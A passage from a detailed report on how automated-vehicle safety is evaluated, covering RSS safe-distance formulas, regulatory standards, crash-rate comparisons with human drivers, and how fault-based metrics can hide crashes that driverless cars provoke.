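| vr, vf | Speeds of the rear and front cars |
| t | Response time before the rear car starts to brake |
| a | The most the rear car might accelerate during that time |
| b_min | The least braking the rear car will then apply |
| b_max | The hardest braking it has to expect from the front car |

In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max just as the rear car is speeding up. During the response time, the rear car travels vr·t + a·t²/2 and reaches a speed of vr + a·t. Braking at b_min, it needs another (vr + a·t)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The front car travels vf²/(2·b_max) before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

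d = vr·t + a·t²/2 + (vr + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − vf²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Comparing only the stopping positions is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the front car is the slower of the two, it stays slower until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 m while responding and 32 m while braking. The front car covers 14.06 m while braking. The minimum gap is 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 m.

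The result depends heavily on the values chosen.

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 20.9 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 15.0 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 39.8 m |

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives 0.3 s as a sample response time, with the other values as in the example. Assuming that the car in front could brake harder makes a crash less likely, but a fleet that kept 40 m gaps at 34 mph would slow traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to set the values. Mathematics cannot settle that decision because it depends partly on how much risk to accept.

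### From a safe distance to responsibility

A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and each car must then make a "proper response". When one car follows another, the rear car must accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *b_max*. If the cars collide, any car that failed to make its proper response is responsible.

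The main theorem is that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules. The proof for a single lane is by induction. The cars start at a safe distance, and they cannot collide without first entering a dangerous situation. When that happens, the gap has only just become too short, so a rear car that responds properly has room to stop. The dangerous situation ends without a collision, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the result to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users.

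The theorem assumes that everyone follows the rules. If other cars might break them, a car that follows them is guaranteed only that it will not be "responsible" for a crash. Roohi and colleagues point out that this follows directly from the definition of "responsible". Rules that required nothing would provide the same guarantee, because nobody could break them. To be useful, the rules must also prevent crashes, or at least ensure that somebody has broken them whenever a crash happens. Roohi and colleagues rewrote RSS for a straight road with delayed observations and left open whether every crash would have a responsible party under their version.

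### What happens when other people break the rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that motorway drivers commonly leave a gap of much less than 1.5 seconds, which is 45 m at 30 m/s (67 mph). With the values in the example, RSS would require 79 m at that speed. Different values for humans would change the figure, but many drivers would probably still break the rule in ordinary driving. If one of them ran into an automated car, that driver would normally be responsible under RSS.

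RSS has a similar problem with pedestrians. If someone waiting at a red pedestrian signal steps out when an approaching car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, and the rules allow it to approach at normal speed. That may be a reasonable way to assign blame, but a careful driver might still slow down on seeing a distracted child at the kerb.

Supporters can reply that RSS requires more than avoiding blame. Under RSS, a car should be able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, and the fifth principle makes this a duty. If another road user fails to respond properly, the car must take evasive action whenever it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else. A car that could have swerved safely but did not is therefore responsible too. Even with a green light, a car may not hit another that is stuck in the junction if it has room to stop.

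This answers part of the objection. In the earlier formula for total harm, RSS is meant to remove I, the crashes the system initiates, and the evasion rule should raise a, the share of other people's conflicts it avoids. But the duty to evade begins only when the situation is already dangerous, and the software plans its escape by assuming that the other car will keep its current acceleration. A human who sees a driver weaving between lanes might drop back much earlier, which the evasion rule does not require.

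### Wrong values and missing information

If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops nearly 3 m sooner than the formula allows for. A rear car that brakes at only the required minimum of 4 m/s² then hits it at about 4.7 m/s (11 mph), and the front car is responsible because it braked too hard. The evasion rule works well here, because the rear car can avoid the crash by braking at 4.4 m/s².

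A mistake about the car's own brakes is harder to correct. If worn brakes let the rear car slow at only 3 m/s², it hits the front car at 8 m/s (18 mph) and is responsible for the crash. This can happen even though the proof is mathematically correct, because its assumption about the rear car's braking is false.

Roohi and colleagues found another doubtful assumption in RSS, which allows a car time to respond to danger but assumes that it knows other cars' positions and speeds without delay. If that information is slightly old, the gap may already be too short when the software calculates that it is safe. A designer could add the delay to t, and an extra 0.2 seconds would lengthen the gap in the example to 30.5 m, but Roohi and colleagues caution that any repair would need its own proof.

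Errors in perception can matter more than delays. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software at one point predicted that Elaine Herzberg would continue along the next lane, although she was walking across the road. A planner using RSS might have calculated from that prediction that the sideways distance was safe and driven on. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing separately, with backup sensors and statistical testing, so their theorem about driving decisions does not guarantee that the whole car is safe.

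Some hazards are hidden from even a perfect sensor. Suppose a robotaxi is following a van at a safe distance, and the van swerves at the last moment around a stopped car. The robotaxi must also swerve if it can do so safely, but a car beside it may prevent that. RSS lets the robotaxi assume that the van was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead, so the robotaxi is not responsible if it hits the stopped car. The van broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a crash like this may have no clear responsible party, so a count of at-fault crashes could omit it.

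Under RSS, the faster the software assumes a child hidden behind a parked car might move, the more slowly the vehicle must pass. RSS allows this assumed speed to vary by place, so a regulator could require a higher one near schools. Koopman's criticism of the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica would then be partly a dispute about what speed to assume.

### Braking without a good reason

The basic rules limit how hard the front car may brake but do not require it to have a reason for braking. Suppose a robotaxi in the example brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist. The human driver behind is 25.7 m away, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², hitting the robotaxi at about 4.2 m/s (9 mph). Under the basic rules, only the human is at fault, for reacting too slowly.

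The evasion rule might change this if the robotaxi's software had correctly detected that the road ahead was clear. When the driver behind failed to brake in time, the robotaxi would have to release its own brakes if that would prevent the collision. But if the software wrongly detected an obstacle, driving on would appear to cause another crash, so the rule would not require it and the driver behind would not be protected.

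Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue against relying on simulators partly because a new driving policy might occasionally do something "weird" that confuses human drivers and causes a crash, and a simulator could miss this. Proof that a car complies with RSS could miss the same problem if the strange behaviour stayed within the permitted limits. Finding crashes provoked by lawful driving requires evidence of how people react to it.

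### How RSS can still help an evaluator

RSS gives engineers a more definite rule to test than "drive carefully". Hasuo describes a design in which complex software normally drives the car, and a simpler controller takes over when the gap is about to become unsafe. Engineers need to verify only the simpler controller and the switch between the two. The design works only in the types of traffic situation for which somebody has written and proved rules, and there are a great many of them. Hasuo also notes that people had checked the existing proofs by hand, without software to catch mistakes.

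The safe distance can also be used to measure risk. Subtracting the minimum safe gap from the actual gap gives a score that is negative when the cars are too close. An evaluator could record every negative score, including those caused by a car behind, instead of only those for which the automated car was responsible. If drivers kept getting dangerously close after the automated car stopped suddenly, the evaluator would see a problem before anyone was hurt.

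### What later standards require

Later standards borrow some of these ideas, but they differ in how much they require.

| Standard | Main requirement | Compared with staying blameless | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2846 | Developers consider a minimum set of assumptions about other road users | Less, because it sets no pass mark | Published in 2022; voluntary |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The system causes no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions | Similar, with a duty to avoid others' crashes where safe | In force since 2021 for automated lane keeping |
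| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | More | Regulation 185 not yet adopted; the global regulation needs national action |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Vehicles match careful and competent drivers, and road safety improves | More, because it includes the overall effect | Enacted but not fully in operation |

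IEEE, an engineering association, wrote IEEE 2846 to guide developers on what to expect from other road users. In slides prepared before IEEE 2846 was published, IEEE (2022) defined "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Foreseeable behaviour can therefore be illegal, so developers have to consider a pedestrian crossing against a signal or a driver ignoring someone else's right of way, even though that pedestrian or driver would usually be at fault.

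The standard lists the quantities that developers must make assumptions about, such as how hard a car ahead might brake, but does not set their values, and the evidence does not always support a single one. In the studies that IEEE reviewed, maximum pedestrian speeds ranged from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for jaywalkers running at an intersection. A car that planned only for the lowest figure could encounter pedestrians moving much faster than that. German rules, by contrast, allow developers to assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would lengthen the gap in the example to 28.5 m.

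IEEE 2846 excludes perception errors and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe, according to its working group's web page (*WG*). The page also lists a 2024 guide to choosing and checking the values used in the standard's assumptions, and a 2025 amendment still awaiting publication. A company that cites the standard has shown that it considered certain assumptions, which is weaker evidence of safety than a low crash rate.

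UN Regulation No. 157 comes closer to a rule about blame, because it prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Like the fifth RSS principle, it also requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. These requirements are open to interpretation, because an engineer has to decide which mistakes by others are foreseeable and what a system could have done in time. Using a simulated driver is one way to decide.

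In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved broader rules for self-driving cars. Their central principle, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reported from the January draft, is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This requires more than avoiding blame, because a careful driver also avoids many crashes that others start and does not brake hard for no reason. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must monitor and report how their systems perform on the road, which could reveal harm that the approval tests missed.

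The new rules do not yet bind most manufacturers. United Nations (2026) announced a six-month objection period on 30 July, and UN Regulation No. 185 will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. The separate global regulation, which is open to the United States, does not automatically change national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country has to use its own process to incorporate all or part of it.

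Regulators also have to decide how to test for a competent and careful driver. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had applied this standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal would accept comparisons with a reference driver as well as approaches that assess the car's behaviour. Manufacturers could therefore mean different things when they claim to meet the standard. One might compare its car with a demanding model of a human driver, while another might rely on driving rules like those in RSS. The UN guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026, with a vote expected in March.

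The UK's Automated Vehicles Act has a second test that RSS lacks. The government must write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety in Great Britain than there would be without the vehicles. The second aim is a form of counterfactual harm reduction, so a fleet that obeyed every driving rule but led to more injuries would fail it, whoever was to blame for the crashes. In 2025 the government said it planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

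## Checking for crashes that a blameless system provokes

The driver behind normally takes the blame for a rear-end crash, so a company could improve its fault record by making its software quicker to brake, even if the extra stops caused more crashes than they prevented.

Suppose a company prevents 0.5 at-fault crashes per million miles by adjusting its software to brake at the first sign of an obstacle. The change also adds 1,000 unnecessary hard stops per million miles, and in one of every 500 such stops another vehicle hits the car from behind. It therefore provokes two crashes per million miles, four times as many as it prevents.

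### Two motorcycle crashes and a recall

Unnecessary braking led to a recall at Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. On 24 April 2024, one of its test cars in Las Vegas braked for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was speeding up, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind another test car and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car. In its recall chronology, Zoox says the software braked "unnecessarily hard" both times. Both riders had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024).

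NHTSA found the crashes in Zoox's SGO reports and opened an investigation on 10 May. Its *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) notes that both cars had braked for someone who was not in front of them. NHTSA considered the risk to people behind particularly acute because they cannot reasonably anticipate such a stop.

The letter requested the number of miles the software had driven each month, how often it had braked harder than 0.4 g, and how often a car had been in a collision after braking for someone who was not ahead of it. It did not request information about who was legally at fault. The 0.4 g threshold is a little over half the limit that Uber had set for automatic braking in Tempe. With the requested figures, an investigator can calculate how often the software brakes hard per mile and how often those stops end in a crash.

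NHTSA analysed Zoox's data and concluded that the company's cars had "contributed to" four collisions. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) adds that all four involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and that three caused injuries. The SGO did not require a report of the fourth, so someone relying on the public crash data would have missed it.

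Zoox took interim measures the day after each crash. It updated the software in its test cars in July and in its driverless cars in November. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the update addressed two situations in which the car could brake too hard. In one, the car's light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near a crosswalk beside the car. In the other, a motorcyclist or cyclist was approaching quickly from behind.

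Zoox told NHTSA that neither fault was a safety defect, because the situations were rare and any harm was likely to be minor. It still filed a recall in March 2025, citing NHTSA's position. The recall covered 258 driving systems, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025).

The recall did not settle who was legally at fault, and a court could still have found that a motorcyclist was following too closely or overtaking carelessly. A company that counted only its at-fault crashes might therefore have recorded none of these crashes. Four collisions cannot show whether Zoox's cars crashed more often than human drivers, and NHTSA's published summary gives no mileage. Zoox reported no further cases after 28 April 2024, which suggests that its changes worked, but without the mileage it is hard to know how many cases to expect had it changed nothing.

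### The shuttle that stopped in Las Vegas

A vehicle can also contribute to a crash by stopping gently and staying where it is. On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas, on its first day of carrying passengers, approached a delivery truck that was backing into an alley. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) reports that the shuttle detected the truck from 45 metres away and began slowing at 30 metres. It stopped 3 metres from the truck, as its software was designed to do for any obstacle. The truck kept coming, and 11 seconds later its front tyre hit the shuttle. Nobody was hurt.

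Police cited the truck driver for backing into an exit-only alley. He had seen the shuttle and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. The NTSB named his decision to back into the alley and this assumption as the probable cause.

The NTSB also listed as a contributing factor that the shuttle's attendant was not in a position to take manual control. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, and the hand-held controller he needed to drive it or sound the horn was in a storage compartment. He and the passengers waved at the truck driver instead. Afterwards the operating company told attendants to keep the controller available throughout each trip.

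Many human drivers would have stopped further back, and most would have used the horn during those 11 seconds. If either action would have prevented the collision, the shuttle provoked the crash, even though it was stationary and the truck driver broke the law. A simulation benchmark that never counts a collision against a stationary car would not have counted this one against the shuttle.

### How often other vehicles hit the system's cars

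Individual crashes can show that a system sometimes provokes crashes, but not how often. An evaluator can test whether it does so more than human drivers by comparing how often other vehicles hit the system's cars, per mile driven, with how often they hit human-driven cars on similar roads. If the system's behaviour is provoking crashes, its cars should be hit more often.

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found the automated car at fault in only one of 12 crashes reported in California. In most of the others, they thought the underlying cause was the other driver's mistaken expectation of how the automated car would behave. Those crashes fit the description of provoked ones, but the researchers had no comparison showing how often the same misunderstandings happen between human drivers.

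Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, studied 26 crashes reported between September 2014 and March 2017. They judged the automated car not at fault in 22, and two of the other four happened while a person was driving. About 62% of the crashes were rear-end collisions, compared with about 30% for ordinary cars. In most of these collisions, the automated car was in front and moving slowly or stopped.

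The share of crashes that are rear-end crashes can double without their rate rising. If a car avoided most other kinds of crash and was hit from behind as often as before, rear-end crashes would make up more of its total. Favarò and colleagues favoured this explanation but could not test it, because they did not calculate a separate rate for rear-end crashes.

Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, used California's crash and mileage reports up to March 2020 to calculate the rate at which automated vehicles were struck from behind. Companies had to report even harmless bumps, which human drivers rarely report to the police. He therefore compared this rate with data from a study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers and recorded minor crashes too.

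| Vehicles | Times hit from behind per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All automated test cars | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Waymo, mostly suburban | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Cruise, mostly central San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
| Human drivers, dense urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |

Other vehicles hit the test cars almost five times as often as they hit human-driven cars in general, but only a little over twice as often as they hit human-driven cars in business areas. Waymo's range overlaps with the human range for business areas, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Cruise's rate is much higher than any of the human rates. But the human rate for dense urban areas is based on only about five crashes, and central San Francisco may be harder to drive in than most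 of the places that rate covers.

Goodall also found that, while moving, the automated cars were hit about as often as human-driven cars in urban or business areas, but while stopped, they were hit 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for human drivers in business areas. He concluded that if the cars' behaviour was contributing, the problem was more likely when and where they stopped than how hard they braked. This fits with reports that automated cars stopped completely at stop signs and before turning right on red, where many people roll through. However, a car that brakes hard and stops just before impact also counts as stopped, so the data do not rule out hard braking as a factor.

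Some of those stops may have been worth making. A car that stops fully before turning right may avoid hitting pedestrians but get bumped from behind more often, and Goodall notes that many minor crashes may be preferable to a few severe ones. So if a system is hit often, that is a reason to investigate its stops, but it doesn't prove the system is dangerous.

The results for more serious crashes are much better. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same metropolitan areas, leaving out freeways. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The table covers rear-end crashes between two vehicles.

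| What happened | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 13 | 22 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| The Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 22 | 91% lower | 98% to 63% lower |

If Waymo's clean fault record came from provoking crashes that were blamed on other drivers, the first row should show its cars being hit more often than human-driven cars. They were probably hit less often. The range barely includes no difference, but it makes a large increase very unlikely. The comparison may even be slightly unfair to Waymo, because the company operates in dense parts of these metropolitan areas, and Goodall found human drivers are hit more often in busy areas.

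The improvement since Goodall's study could be due to better software, different cities or the exclusion of minor crashes. Across all the companies in their sample, Teoh and colleagues judged 209 of 262 front-to-rear crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report. Waymo's cars could still provoke many such crashes without affecting the 40% figure, which also excludes crashes with three or more vehicles, such as the one in Denver.

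Teoh and colleagues also found signs that automated cars sometimes contribute to rear-end crashes without being the striking vehicle. Among 53 of the more serious front-to-rear crashes, the automated car was the striking vehicle in three, but the researchers judged it a likely or possible main contributor in seven. They therefore thought an automated car might be the main contributor in at least four crashes where it was not the striking vehicle. These crashes involved several companies and include supervised testing, so they should not all count against Waymo.

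A smaller company would struggle to pass this test quickly. If its cars were hit from behind exactly as often as Teoh and colleagues found that human-driven cars are, it would need to record about 116 such crashes, over roughly 270 million miles, to rule out a 20% increase with 95% confidence. It would detect a problem much sooner by counting minor bumps and hard braking.

### Estimating exposure without mileage

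Most companies do not publish enough mileage data to compare crash rates. Researchers can instead use quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much each group drives from its share of the vehicles struck in crashes. The method assumes that careless drivers hit whoever happens to be ahead, so the struck vehicles are roughly a random sample of traffic. If a group makes up 10% of struck vehicles but 20% of striking ones, its drivers probably strike others twice as often per mile as the average driver.

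Jang divided the number of rear-end crashes in which an automated car struck another vehicle by the number in which it was struck. The result was 0.121, with a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.23, compared with 1.000 for human drivers. It barely changed when the crashes were selected in different ways. Without Waymo's crashes it was 0.143, but the range widened to 0 to 0.45.

Provoked crashes undermine the assumption behind the method, because a car that brakes abruptly gets hit more often than its mileage would predict. Let s be the rate at which a fleet strikes others and r the rate at which others strike it, both as multiples of the human rate. Jang's ratio is then s/r. Very different fleets can have the same ratio:

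| Fleet | s | r | Ratio s/r | Rear-end crashes per mile compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit less often than humans | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 66% lower |
| Hit as often as humans | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 44% lower |
| Hit twice as often | 0.24 | 2 | 0.12 | 12% higher |

The last fleet provokes so many crashes that it has more rear-end collisions than human drivers do, yet its ratio is just as good. A low ratio therefore cannot show that a fleet is safer overall, but it is still good evidence that automated cars seldom run into the vehicle ahead. If they did so as often as human drivers, the ratio could be this low only if other vehicles hit them more than eight times as often as they hit human-driven cars. The figures from Teoh and colleagues make that implausible for Waymo.

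Jang's check for abrupt braking does not rule out the possibility that automated cars provoke rear-end crashes by braking hard more often. In rear-end crashes, 52% of automated cars were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. A car hit while still braking is moving at impact, so more frequent hard braking could produce this difference.

In other kinds of crash, the automated cars were stationary much more often than human-driven ones. They were stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars, and in 42% of crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, compared with 5%. The automated cars may have stopped to avoid a collision that someone else was about to cause, or stopped in awkward places. An evaluator who looked only at rear-end crashes could miss sideswipes that the automated cars provoked.

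### Handing back control just before impact

In supervised testing, a company can also miss provoked crashes by recording them as human driving. If the software brakes oddly and the test driver takes control one second before someone hits the car, the software was not driving at impact. Uber's software disengaged 0.02 seconds before the crash in Tempe that killed Elaine Herzberg, so a count that included only crashes with the software engaged at impact could have left hers out.

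Drivers in California often took over before a crash. Favarò and colleagues list six such cases among 26 crashes. In three crashes, the software had started braking when the driver took control and tried something else. Drivers may have had good reasons to intervene, but the software's behaviour could still have helped create the danger.

Companies had marked 88 crashes as happening in manual mode, but Goodall found that the software had been driving immediately before 31 of them, so he counted those as automated. The 31 included 18 of the 122 crashes in which another vehicle hit an automated car from behind. Leaving out the 18 would have lowered Cruise's rate of these rear-end crashes from 43.6 to 33.1 per million miles, but Waymo's only from 10.4 to 10.2. How such crashes are classified therefore affects comparisons between companies as well as with human drivers.

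The SGO requires a report if the software was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash, which keeps last-moment takeovers in the federal data but also brings in some crashes in which a person had been driving for many seconds. Teoh and colleagues read the crash descriptions to determine who was driving. They counted last-moment evasive takeovers as automated driving and excluded crashes in which the person had been driving for longer. They want the SGO to record who or what was driving immediately before impact, and to distinguish remote workers who drive the car from those who only advise the software.

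A 30-second window can still miss some crashes. If the software stops a car in a dangerous place and then shuts down, someone might hit the car a minute later. NHTSA also narrowed the reporting rules on 16 June 2025 by setting minimum levels of property damage, close to those for police reports. The change makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but it excludes many of the light bumps that could give early warning of odd braking. If a company reports fewer rear-end bumps after that date, the new rules may fully explain the drop.

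### Findings that would show blame shifting to others

No single figure settles whether a system provokes crashes, but several kinds of evidence can point the same way.

| Evidence | Suggests provoked crashes | Suggests few or none |
|---|---|---|
| How often others hit the system's cars, per mile | More often than human-driven cars on similar roads | No more often, with enough miles to rule out a meaningful increase |
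| Hard braking | Frequent stops with no hazard ahead | Rare, or mostly for real hazards |
| Software updates | Fewer crashes after an update removes unusual stops | No change after such an update |
| Independent review of crashes | Reviewers often name the struck car as a main contributor | Reviewers rarely do |
| Crashes between other vehicles nearby | More common than around human-driven cars | No more common |

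The clearest sign that a system is shifting blame to others would be a low rate of at-fault crashes and a high rate of being hit, especially if both rates changed after the same software update. To rule out blame shifting, an evaluator would need to find no increase in how often others hit the system's cars, in both minor and serious crashes. The last row of the table matters because a system can provoke a crash without its car being touched, as in the San Francisco freeway crash.

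There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars did not greatly increase serious rear-end crashes on ordinary city streets up to 2024. The evidence is weaker for minor bumps and for crashes between other vehicles, and it does not cover freeways, where an unnecessary stop is more dangerous. Jang's ratio suggests that other companies' cars also strike others less often than they are struck, but without mileage, outsiders can't tell how many of the crashes those cars provoked. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location. NHTSA already asked Zoox for such figures and counts of hard braking after two motorcyclists were hurt.

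## Comparing total harm with a human benchmark

An evaluator can measure the harm in a fleet's crashes without deciding who was to blame for them. The evaluator counts every crash of a given severity, divides by the miles driven and compares the result with the rate for human drivers. Most of the work goes into making the two rates comparable, and the choices involved can change the answer a great deal.

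### How 1,692 reports became 64 crashes

The evaluator starts by choosing which outcome to count. Deaths and serious injuries matter most and are nearly always recorded, but they are rare. Minor crashes are common, but human drivers often don't report them. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues therefore counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police. They allowed for the fact that a robotaxi's exposed sensors can be expensive to replace after even a light knock.

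The reports then need cleaning because many crashes appear in the SGO data several times. Companies send updates, and two companies sometimes had to report the same crash.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| SGO records, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the software driving and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
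| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving a Waymo with no human driver | 64 |

Two of the three researchers had to agree on how to classify each crash, and all three discussed the remaining disagreements. They kept the doubtful cases, which makes Waymo look slightly worse. Their judgements also fit other evidence in the reports, where the companies had noted police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers considered reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest.

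The result depends heavily on the cut-off for which crashes count. Driverless Waymos had 372 crashes in the cleaned sample, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 83% above the human rate of police-reported crashes, but the comparison is unfair to Waymo because it includes crashes too minor to be reported. Only 25 of the 372 were clearly reportable, and counting those alone would put Waymo 88% below the human rate, which is too favorable to Waymo. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of 308 minor crashes, which is unlikely because the police were seldom involved in such crashes.

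Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city and year, and they totaled about 50 million for the study period. For human drivers, the researchers used federal estimates for the same urban areas, which totaled 222 billion miles. They excluded freeway miles from both totals because driverless Waymos did not yet use freeways.

The human benchmark came from police-reported crashes in California, Arizona and Texas. It has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi fleet's record counts every one of its vehicles that crashes. Waymo gives the example of two people who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make a fleet look about 1.8 times as bad as it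 was compared with human drivers.

An evaluator also needs to correct for human drivers' unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and more than half of all crashes. The evaluator can add the missing crashes to the human total or, as Teoh and colleagues did, remove from the robotaxi total the crashes that people would not have reported.

Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from Waymo's side, which has only 64 crashes, while the human side has more than 900,000. The range accounts only for chance, not for a mistake in the mileage or a biased reading of the reports.

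### Why the cities differ

The overall figure hides large differences between cities. The ranges below treat the human rates as exact.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 84% to 66% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 58% to 4% lower |
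| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 89% to 37% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

The Austin result is almost meaningless, because one crash more or fewer would have changed the rate by half. The San Francisco result deserves more attention, but the comparison there was probably biased against Waymo, because its cars drove mainly in the dense city while the human rate covers a wider region that includes Oakland.

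The human benchmark in Phoenix may have been too generous to Waymo. Arizona required drivers to report crashes that caused $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in the other two states, so the human rate there includes more minor crashes. Federal estimates of human mileage also fell by 18% in Phoenix and rose by 29% in San Francisco between 2023 and 2024, which Teoh and colleagues think may be an error or a change in state reporting. If San Francisco's human rate had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's advantage there would have been 43% instead of 35%.

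These problems matter less for the total. Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently among the cities, so the overall comparison could have been misleading even if every city's rate were right. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city corrects for this and gives an expected 192 crashes. Waymo's 64 crashes are 67% below that.

### Waymo's figures for 271 million miles

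Waymo's own comparison covers far more driving. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault. The expected numbers below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
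|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely, but the 95% range is still about 85% to 99%. Waymo counts an injury to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

Kusano and colleagues, whose method Waymo uses, broke the comparison down by crash type in a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million miles. Waymo now applies the same breakdown to the longer record.

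| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo appears to have avoided. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, in which the other vehicle usually hits the Waymo. IIHS's smaller sample included only three reportable crashes with cyclists, too few to confirm the result for cyclists. That rate was 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty range ran from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

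Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison consistent but excludes crashes like the one on the San Francisco freeway.

### How much depends on the benchmark

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes and Waymo found 82% fewer, using different methods. Waymo counts every reported injury, however slight, so the crash rate for its cars is higher than in the IIHS study. It also raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, and adjusts that rate for where Waymo's cars drive.

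The adjustment for location divides a city into small areas and weights each area's human crash rate by the fleet's mileage there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. A fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs would get a benchmark of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8, even if most human driving took place in the suburbs.

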